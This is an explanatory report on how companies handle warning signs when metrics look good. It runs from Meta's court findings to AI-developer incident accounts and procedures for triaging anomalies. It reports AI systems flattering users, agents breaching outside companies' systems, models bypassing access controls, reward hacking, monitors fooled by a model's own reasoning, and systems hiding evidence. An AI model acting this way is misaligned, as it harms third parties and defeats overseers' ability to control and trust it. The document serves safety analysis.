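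The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several internal documents about warnings and growth.

| Internal document | What it reported |
| --- | --- |
| Assessment of contact with children on Instagram, June 2019 | Teens made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who seek to exploit children) |
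| Presentation about teens, May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| Employee's chat message, October 2020 | The "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of prohibited connections between adults and minors |
| Presentation on late-night use, August 2022 | 18.3 percent of teens using Instagram in a week showed behavior associated with problematic use |
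| Research presentation, June 2023 | Ranking for teens was "especially driven by engagement terms," and teens had worse experiences than adults |

Witnesses testified that a 2018 report described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like." Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. If he is right, its tests would have been poorly suited to finding harms that build up over months.

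The judge found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. Meta's experts argued that studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems, but the judge considered their analysis too narrow. The judge also found that the platforms provide a valuable service and that other companies share responsibility.

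These findings show what staff knew and how the systems were designed, but not whether anyone discounted warning signs. The 2020 presentation shows that staff understood how notifications affected time spent. It doesn't show that a manager rejected a proposal to send fewer notifications because it would reduce time spent. The chat message shows that one employee knew about the dangerous recommendations, but the ruling doesn't show how far up the company the message went.

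The other cases provide less evidence. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman alleged that Meta and YouTube had deliberately hooked her as a child while knowing the risks, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The jury found both companies liable on March 25. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta appealed in July. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That settlement ended a separate trial and does not establish what managers knew.

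### What the documents leave out

People who wanted to show that the company had behaved badly chose much of this material, and in a lawsuit each side picks the exhibits that help its case. Haugen's lawyers redacted most employees' names, and the disclosed documents are not exhaustive, as Canal Meio notes. Without the names, it is often hard to tell whether a warning came from a senior researcher or a new hire, or whether the person who replied had any authority.

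The company objected to how outsiders interpreted its research. Its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, said that staff had written the documents for colleagues who understood their limitations, according to Verdict. That caution is reasonable for small surveys and informal messages, but it matters less for the record of what Zuckerberg decided and why. That record is also limited, because it is Stepanov's account of a meeting rather than a transcript.

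As in most case histories, the largest omission is concerns that proved harmless or that managers dealt with at once. Merrill and Oremus write that executives sometimes heeded the integrity teams' warnings and sometimes seemingly dismissed them, but nobody outside the company can calculate how often they did each. If researchers had a complete list of proposed launches, with the expected gain in engagement, the known harm and the decision for each, they could check whether managers tolerated more harm when the gain was larger.

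### Overlooked or accepted

The decision about reshares fits acceptance better than any other route. Staff had looked for the problem and found it, and their report reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nothing in Stepanov's memo suggests that Zuckerberg thought the problem was imaginary. He would approve the remedy only if it did not reduce engagement much, so the memo, written at the time, records both the fault and the benefit.

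The insurer's head of claims doubted that the fault was real, whereas Zuckerberg, on Stepanov's account, was weighing a known fault against the engagement that fixing it would lose. His condition also implies that he might have approved the same remedy if engagement had held steady. Case histories usually don't record what would have changed a decision.

This is good evidence that a performance measure can determine what happens to a warning. It is weaker evidence that success makes managers complacent, because Facebook adopted the 2018 formula when engagement was falling and had reason to fear another decline. As with JPMorgan's traders, the wish to avoid a loss may explain the leniency at least as well as satisfaction with good results does.

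Other parts of the record fit other routes. In 2019 a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, so halving the score of a harmful post could still leave it at the top of the feed. Apparently nobody had checked whether reducing scores this way worked on the most popular posts. The stated reason for the 2019 decision to keep the angry reaction's weight was caution about judging emotions, and growth may or may not have played a part.

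Accepting a known harm can be defensible. Any ranking formula will promote some bad posts, and the 2018 change did help people see more from those close to them. One employee also noted that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. However, the company benefited from engagement while users and the public bore much of the harm. Managers can also overestimate how much a remedy will reduce activity. Removing the angry reaction apparently did not reduce activity on Facebook, although that doesn't show that changing the treatment of reshares would have had as little effect.

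More monitoring would have helped with the unlimited scores, because anyone who checked could have found the fault. It would have done little about the reshares, because staff had already measured the problem and the person who decided whether to fix it was also responsible for engagement.

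## AI developers' reports on warnings they missed

Several companies that build large AI models have published their own accounts of warnings they missed, whereas Facebook's internal documents became public through a whistleblower and the courts. The people who wrote these accounts had access to the evidence but also had reasons to present their employers well. OpenAI has published the most, and two of its accounts describe decisions in enough detail to compare them with the four routes.

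### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behavior, called *sycophancy*, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained its decisions four days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

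OpenAI used four kinds of check before a launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Scores on sets of test questions about math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, plus its answers on topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
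| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results mostly to track progress. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers were more concerned about the update's tone and style.

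OpenAI had to weigh favorable numbers against a vague unease, and it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day.

This is the clearest documented case of good results outweighing an anomaly, because the company says it overrode the testers on the strength of those results. Unlike the JPMorgan and Facebook records, its account also contains no sign that managers were trying to avoid a loss.

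The case is still not a matched comparison. OpenAI would probably have dropped the update if the A/B tests had gone badly, whatever the testers thought, so we can't tell how much their unease alone would have affected the decision. OpenAI also wrote its account after the public had complained, so hindsight may have influenced it.

### Why users' approval was a poor test

The update added a reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests then counted the same kind of feedback. If people reward flattery, the training will produce more of it, and it will appear as an improvement in the tests.

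Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers are uneasy with half of those updates and a fifth of the rest. If testers are uneasy with an update, the chance that it is seriously sycophantic rises from 10 to about 22 percent. How much a good A/B test result changes that chance depends on how users react to flattery.

| How often updates do well in A/B tests | Chance of serious sycophancy after tester unease and a good A/B test |
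| --- | --- |
| 30% of sycophantic updates, 60% of others | 12% |
| 60% of both | 22% |
| 90% of sycophantic updates, 60% of others | 29% |

OpenAI's decision made sense only if something like the top row was true, and there was reason to doubt that. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that researchers had studied sycophancy for years. He quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks it probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. The person who clicks ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is always the one who wrote the prompt.

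Lambert is fairly sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimates that the checks produced hundreds of signals, nearly all of them good, and says that AI researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings. With so many measurements, people can easily assume that they cover everything important. He considers the launch a mistake and rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train model behavior at several companies told him they were not thinking about increasing engagement.

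According to a harsher *New York Times* investigation, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it for the sake of engagement. Chief executive Sam Altman had also been receiving emails since March about conversations in which people felt understood as never before. These emails looked like praise, but some turned out to be warning signs, because the chatbot had been validating delusions in the conversations they described.

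The two accounts disagree about what the testers said. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. If so, managers discounted a vague warning because the numbers looked good. If the *Times* is right, managers knew about the sycophancy and accepted it, much as Zuckerberg reportedly did with the fault in reshares. In both accounts, managers based their decision on how users responded.

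### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. They show that OpenAI staff had seen related behavior about six weeks before the intrusion.

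| Date | Signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
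| July 4 to 7 | An internal service failed, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 19 to 21 | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected them to the intrusion on July 20 and announced this the next day |

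Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on July 17 to ask whether its own data was affected.

The May observation best fits the route in which a report never reaches someone who can act. The June alert is harder to classify because OpenAI records the responders' advice but not their reasons. They correctly linked the activity to the agents and let the test continue. They may have thought the activity was harmless, or that it was a real problem but did not justify stopping. In July, managers acted, but they treated the problem as a security breach to repair. They did not realize the significance of agents communicating when they were supposed to work separately.

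OpenAI gives mainly organizational reasons for missing the warnings. It writes that such behavior does not always fit its existing categories for safety or security incidents, and recognizing it can take several specialist teams. It also says it needs to clarify which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve a restart. The summary says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, whereas the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have."

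### Whether good scores explain the delay

These accounts don't show that staff let the tests continue because the agents were scoring well, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion came from those 198. OpenAI also found that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

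Staff may have explained away the June alert more because of the test's purpose than because of its results. The test measured how well agents could exploit weaknesses in software, so staff expected some behavior that would have been alarming elsewhere. An alert about hacking is less informative during a hacking test, much as anomalies on the shuttle were less informative when they were routine. The alert would therefore have been easier to explain away even if the agents had been scoring badly.

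Scores may have contributed in a different way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that models sometimes received rewards in training after using unintended methods. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for completing the task. This is another example of scores produced by cheating. It helps explain why the agents behaved as they did, but not why people who saw the behavior let it continue.

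Managers may also have wanted to avoid delaying the tests. They resumed testing a day after the rebuilt service came online, and OpenAI later wrote that its new precautions had caused costly delays to research. Wanting to keep testing is a different motive from being reassured by good results, and OpenAI quotes no message from the time that mentions either. A note from June 27 that cited the value of the test, or the agents' progress, would change this assessment.

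Outside commentators have mostly seen the case as a failure of organization or security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of OpenAI's incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, but that it could also have done some things better.

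The blogger thezvi made a criticism closer to the normalization of deviance. Writing about a separate case, in which OpenAI paused internal use of a model so it could build safeguards, thezvi argued that people have become "numb" to misbehaving models and respond only when the behavior interferes with current plans. The June decision would fit this pattern. But it isn't clear that the same people saw the signals in May, June and July, so OpenAI's record does not establish that one group gradually lowered its standards, as Vaughan found at NASA. Several groups may each have seen only some of the signals.

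OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, although it is easier to build a detector after learning what to look for. Detection alone is also not enough. A tool gave a warning on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, but the people who investigated it decided not to stop the test.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

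OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Within two days, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A setup error had left the tests connected to the internet without the knowledge of Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic was initially able to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

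In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the relevant records, which staff found only while collecting material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company discovered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | July 11 to 13 | July 20 |
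| Three Claude incidents | April or later | July 23 and 24 |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September |

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by October 16, most of them from May or June, and had often taken months to discover or disclose them. All four incidents it added that week had happened in June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

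These delays mostly fit the route in which nobody looks, since the evidence was in the companies' logs but no one had read the relevant parts. Good scores may sometimes have made this oversight more likely. In one of the June cases, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader marked some of the responses correct and did not consistently flag the behavior. Anyone who relied on the grades could have missed the problem, although Forlini does not report that anyone at OpenAI did.

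In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation. Researchers later replayed the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

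The company had reported milder forms of this behavior before, but its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the problem was. One of its newer types of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A system's own explanation of its behavior is therefore weak grounds for closing a report.

Meta has said much less. On August 5, it announced that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a setup error like Anthropic's. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the company's internal systems. Meta would not give more details of what the model did, according to WUWM (2026), but it promised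 a full account after its investigation. Its August statement therefore doesn't help establish how long such incidents go unnoticed.

### What companies choose to disclose

In most of these cases the company decided whether and when to tell the public. Willison (2026) writes that Google knew in July about similar incidents involving its Gemini models but disclosed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said that the models had done no harm and had stopped once they identified the systems as real.

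OpenAI also did not disclose at first that its agents had been active on a German wiki. Outside researchers found two months of such activity by searching the open web, according to The Next Web, though they had only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. Fortune reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

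The law may not fill this gap. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research only.

The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how well it handles warnings, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of records and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that never searches. The disclosures also omit most of what a researcher would need to test whether strong scores led staff to discount warnings, including what each model had scored when staff first saw the problem, who saw those scores, and how staff handled similar problems in weaker models.

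### The postponed release of Astra

AI developers sometimes act on warning signs in a strong model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the release of its next model, Astra, because early evidence suggested that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on one of its own models over such concerns.

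In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to thezvi, Altman gave a broader reason than hacking ability, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment."

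OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, starting with a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had confirmed the "critical" rating by then, and that it restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Astra's delay shows that a company can hold back a very capable model at considerable cost, but it is weaker evidence about how companies treat anomalies in successful systems. Astra's ability was a large part of the concern, so a better result on a hacking test was a reason for more caution. The delay also came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, when releasing another powerful model without extra precautions would have been hard to defend.

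The two OpenAI launches also differed in what the company had decided beforehand. Its rules already defined a critical level of hacking ability when the evidence about Astra arrived. For GPT-4o, it had no test for sycophancy and no rule for what to do if expert testers were uneasy, so managers had to weigh their unease after seeing the good results.

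## How to keep the review of anomalies apart from performance scores

A company can avoid the choice OpenAI's managers faced over GPT-4o by deciding in advance how to respond to anomalies and withholding performance scores from some of the people who review the anomalies. Other industries have used parts of this procedure for decades. Their rules are easy to copy, but for most of them there is little evidence that they work.

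### Why one combined score fails

Suppose the insurer was choosing between two candidates to replace an older system that agreed with its adjusters 89 percent of the time. A candidate gained one point for each percentage point of improvement and lost three for inventing evidence.

| Candidate | Agreement with adjusters | Points gained | Penalty | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies the photographs | 93% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
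| Copies the contractor's estimate and makes up its reasons | 97% | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The insurer would choose the candidate that makes up its reasons, even though the other one is sound and also beats the old system. A penalty of 10 would reverse the choice. But a system that copied estimates so well that it always matched the adjusters would gain 11 points and still beat the old system after the penalty. A large enough gain cancels any penalty, and faults that raise the score are especially likely to produce such a gain.

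A *blocking condition* is a finding that stops a release or an operation no matter how good the other results are. The insurer could decide that no system goes live while it cites evidence missing from the file. Engineers could lift the block by fixing the fault or by finding the photographs filed under the wrong claim number, but not by raising the agreement rate.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language models in *EvalSafetyGap* and similarly recommend reporting a model's capability, its behavior under attack and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score. They illustrate this approach with ten models but do not test whether it helps people make better decisions. Separate figures may not be enough, because a manager can still mentally subtract safety problems from the capability score.

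Combined scores make sense for small, frequent faults that trade off against each other, such as slow answers and clumsy wording. A company with forty conditions that could each block a release would either release nothing or get used to granting exceptions. The team that wants a release should also not be able to change how a condition is measured, because changing the measure can remove a violation. JPMorgan, for example, ended a breach of its risk limit by adopting a new risk model.

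### A procedure for anomalies nobody foresaw

A company can't write blocking conditions for faults nobody has imagined. For those it needs *anomaly triage*, which means sorting reported anomalies by severity and urgency and deciding who must act on each, and by when. The insurer could have triaged the photographs as follows.

| Step | At the insurer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Record the anomaly before the scores are known | The reviewer logs eleven bad decisions out of 400 before the month's agreement rate comes out |
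| 2. Rate severity and uncertainty without the scores | Two people from outside the claims team rate how harmful invented evidence would be, and how sure they are that the system invented it |
| 3. Give the decision to someone with no reward for the launch | The head of claims gives an opinion, and the chief risk officer decides |
| 4. Set a deadline and a default | If nobody decides within ten working days, adjusters start checking every payout |
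| 5. Require a stated cause before closing | "Filing quirk" counts only if someone finds the eleven photographs |
| 6. Count repeats | A similar case next month reopens the same entry |

### Recording the anomaly

A reviewer who knows that a system agrees with the adjusters 97 percent of the time may not bother to write down eleven odd sentences. Recording them before seeing the score avoids this, and it also keeps the reviewer from describing them more pointedly in hindsight. The record should include how many decisions the reviewer read, since eleven odd sentences in 400 decisions call for a different response than eleven in 40,000.

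The best-known scheme for collecting such reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe unsafe events, most of which ended without harm, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The scheme therefore reduces one of the main reasons people don't report what they know.

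People have sent in well over a million reports, so evidently many find the terms acceptable. No one knows how many accidents the reports have prevented, because engines, training and collision warnings also improved over those decades. The number of reports also can't be used as an accident rate, because reporting is voluntary.

An AI company would struggle to follow this step exactly, because staff who run a live system see its results all day. The best it can do may be to have people from another team read the outputs. The records can also be unreliable. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* says that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommends protecting logging tools as carefully as critical security systems. Evidence can also be lost through ordinary record-keeping. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of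 the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models. The code calls for companies to document relevant information continuously, because the traces of what led up to an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it.

### Rating it without the scores

Raters should separately assess how much harm an anomaly could do if it reflects a real fault and how likely it is to reflect one. If they give only one overall priority, they can end up ranking a serious but uncertain concern below a trivial one that is certain. For example, an anomaly with a 10 percent chance of costing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000, so it deserves attention before one with a 90 percent chance of costing $5,000, which has an expected loss of $4,500.

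Medicine offers fairly direct evidence that what raters know affects their ratings. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 clinical trials in which one set of assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and another set did not. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36 percent, measured as an odds ratio. The size of the bias may not carry over to ratings of an anomaly's severity, because these assessors were judging patients' health. The EU code mentions hiding information from human raters as a way to avoid bias in model evaluations, but it does not apply the idea to severity ratings.

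Hiding the scores can remove useful information, because a good record can be evidence that a fault is less likely. The decision-maker should therefore see the scores after the raters have written down their answers, and should have to explain why the score is relevant to the fault in question. If someone then lowers the severity from "serious" to "minor," the record will show when they did it and what they had just learned. Raters may still guess the scores from office talk, or rate everything as serious to protect themselves. Comparing two independent raters can reveal this overrating, but only if they don't both do it.

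### Who makes the decision

Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee made up of outside doctors and statisticians. The committee sees the results for each treatment as they accumulate, while the trial's sponsor and the doctors treating the patients usually do not. Before it looks at any results, the committee normally agrees on guidelines for stopping the trial. It recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor formally decides.

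The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already giving to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. Every patient first tried a drug, and only those whose irregular beats it suppressed went on to receive either the drug or a placebo, so by the usual measure the drugs had worked in all of them. In April 1989, the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

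In this case, outsiders acted against a treatment with excellent results on its main measure. But their decision depended heavily on the placebo group, because without it the extra deaths could have been attributed to heart disease. Monitoring committees also see benefits and harms together, so they are a precedent for making reviewers independent but not for hiding performance scores from them.

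Banks apply a similar idea to their mathematical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators in April, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes "effective challenge," in which experts question a model from its development to its everyday use. They need enough knowledge to find problems, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. Banks generally validate a model before using it. If an urgent business need requires using the model before it is validated, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely.

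The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance also presents no evidence that validation reduces losses. Its April 2011 predecessor already called for effective challenge, yet nine months later JPMorgan adopted the model that roughly halved its traders' measured risk.

Any one of the three qualities can be missing. The compliance staff whom the FCA criticized had a separate role but knew too little about the algorithms. OpenAI's expert testers knew the model well but could not stop its release. Independence can also go too far, because someone who gets blamed for every disaster but gets no credit for useful launches will block too much. To reduce this problem, the company could have outsiders review a sample of both approvals and refusals, judging each decision by what the person knew at the time.

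### Deadlines and automatic stops

The system usually keeps running while a report is open, so delay has the same effect as approval. A known weakness at Two Sigma stayed unresolved for more than four years. A default action changes this because it takes effect if nobody decides. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

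Trading decisions sometimes have to be made faster than a person can make them. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The check does not depend on how much money the trading program has made. Knight was subject to this rule in 2012 and broke it. Its losses show what can happen without adequate limits, and also that a rule requiring limits does not guarantee that a firm will have adequate ones.

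Technology companies testing new features use *guardrail metrics*, which must not worsen by more than a set amount even if the target measure improves. In 2021 Airbnb said that its guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month. After further analysis and discussion, about 20 of these went ahead and five were stopped. That is a tolerable rate of false alarms for a review that may take only a few days, but Airbnb's figures do not show how many harmful changes the guardrails missed. Guardrails also work only for harms that a company measures, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025.

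Switching a system off is not always the safest default. If a hospital does this with a tool that finds strokes, patients may wait longer for treatment. The insurer's customers will go back to waiting nine days if it switches off its claims system, so the insurer would do better to keep the system running while adjusters check its payouts, as long as it has enough adjusters. Deadlines also create pressure to find a harmless explanation quickly, so the company needs rules about what counts as one.

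### What it takes to close a report

On July 9, 2013, the astronaut Luca Parmitano came back from a spacewalk with water in his helmet. The team blamed his drink bag and did not investigate further. A week later, on his next spacewalk, more than a liter leaked into the helmet and covered his eyes and nose, and he had to find his way back to the airlock almost blind. The water had come from the suit's cooling system, where debris had blocked a part that separates water from air.

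NASA requires staff to report close calls as well as accidents, and it investigated this one much as it would have investigated a death. The investigators found that staff had come to treat small amounts of water in the helmet as normal and to believe that drink bags leaked. A leaking drink bag was a plausible explanation for the water, and staff could easily have checked it before the second spacewalk.

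A closing note should therefore state a cause and describe a test that could have disproved it. If a clerk misfiled the insurer's photographs, a search should turn them up. If the system invents evidence, it should do so again when the reviewer submits test claims without photographs. The head of claims could have ordered both checks in an afternoon.

Causes are harder to establish for AI agents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models' behavior, points out that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model meant harm. Researchers have found benign explanations for most of the published cases they have examined closely. That is a reason to expect most reports to close without drastic action, but the researchers had to investigate to find those explanations. Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests that an investigation should not rely on the model's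 own account alone.

Sometimes nobody will find the cause. If the procedure does not allow for that, people will make one up. "Cause unknown" should be an acceptable answer that leaves the report open and keeps any restrictions in place.

### Counting repeats

Each small anomaly can look harmless on its own, especially if different people see different ones, as may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. Drug regulators look for patterns across many separate reports with a simple comparison called the *proportional reporting ratio*. Suppose regulators have 400 reports of problems with a new drug, and 12 of them mention liver damage. Among 5,000 reports about other drugs, 30 mention it. The ratio is

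(12 / 400) / (30 / 5,000) = 3% / 0.6% = 5

Liver damage therefore makes up five times as large a share of the reports about the new drug. The 95 percent interval is wide because there are so few cases, running from about 2.6 to 9.7, but even the lower end is well above 1. A common rule treats a pattern as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a standard statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

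The ratio does not require knowing how many people took the drug, so it would also suit products like the TruDi surgical system. An AI company could take the reports about one model, work out what share involve invented evidence, and compare it with the share for its other models, without knowing how often people used each.

When Stephen Evans and colleagues introduced the method in 2001, they applied it to 15 new drugs in the UK and found 481 signals. About 70 percent were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 percent needed further investigation. The method rediscovered many known side effects, so it can find real ones. But it cannot show that a drug caused the harm, and these figures do not measure how many unknown side effects it would miss.

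Publicity can distort the ratio. If news coverage prompts another 600 reports about the new drug, all of them about headaches, liver damage now makes up only 12 of the 1,000 reports. The ratio drops from 5 to 2, which weakens the signal even though the number of liver cases hasn't changed.

Looking for many patterns also turns up coincidences. Suppose a company tracks 50 kinds of anomaly, each of which normally occurs once a month on average, and investigates any kind that occurs five or more times in a month. If nothing has changed, the chance of this for any one kind in a given month is about 0.4 percent. Across 50 kinds and 12 months, the company should expect about two false alarms a year. That is a small burden, but it would be much larger if the company investigated whenever a kind occurred twice in a month.

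Counting anomalies fails if teams describe the same anomaly in different words, or if managers are penalized when their count goes up. Penalizing managers may be the more serious problem, because the easiest way to lower a count is to discourage reports.

### What AI developers and laws now require

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative signs, such as the kind of unease its testers had felt, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. However, OpenAI said it would approve each model's behavior by weighing quantitative and qualitative signals, so good metrics could again outweigh testers' concerns. It did not say how strong a qualitative sign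 had to be to block a launch or who would decide.

Most legal requirements apply after harm has occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, so missing information is not a reason to wait. The provider must then investigate and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

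The start date for Article 73 of the AI Act is unclear. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays only parts of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. The two readings may have the same effect, because the delayed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system.

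Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office will receive the reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The insurer's system would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not household claims.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the EU's code of practice, which has a similar schedule and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Two of its provisions come closer to the procedure described here. Companies define in advance what level of risk they would consider unacceptable, and their incident reports include related patterns such as near misses, although a near miss alone does not trigger a reporting deadline.

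California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law takes effect on January 1, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. At least one kind of reportable incident requires no injury. Developers must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a substantially higher risk of catastrophe.

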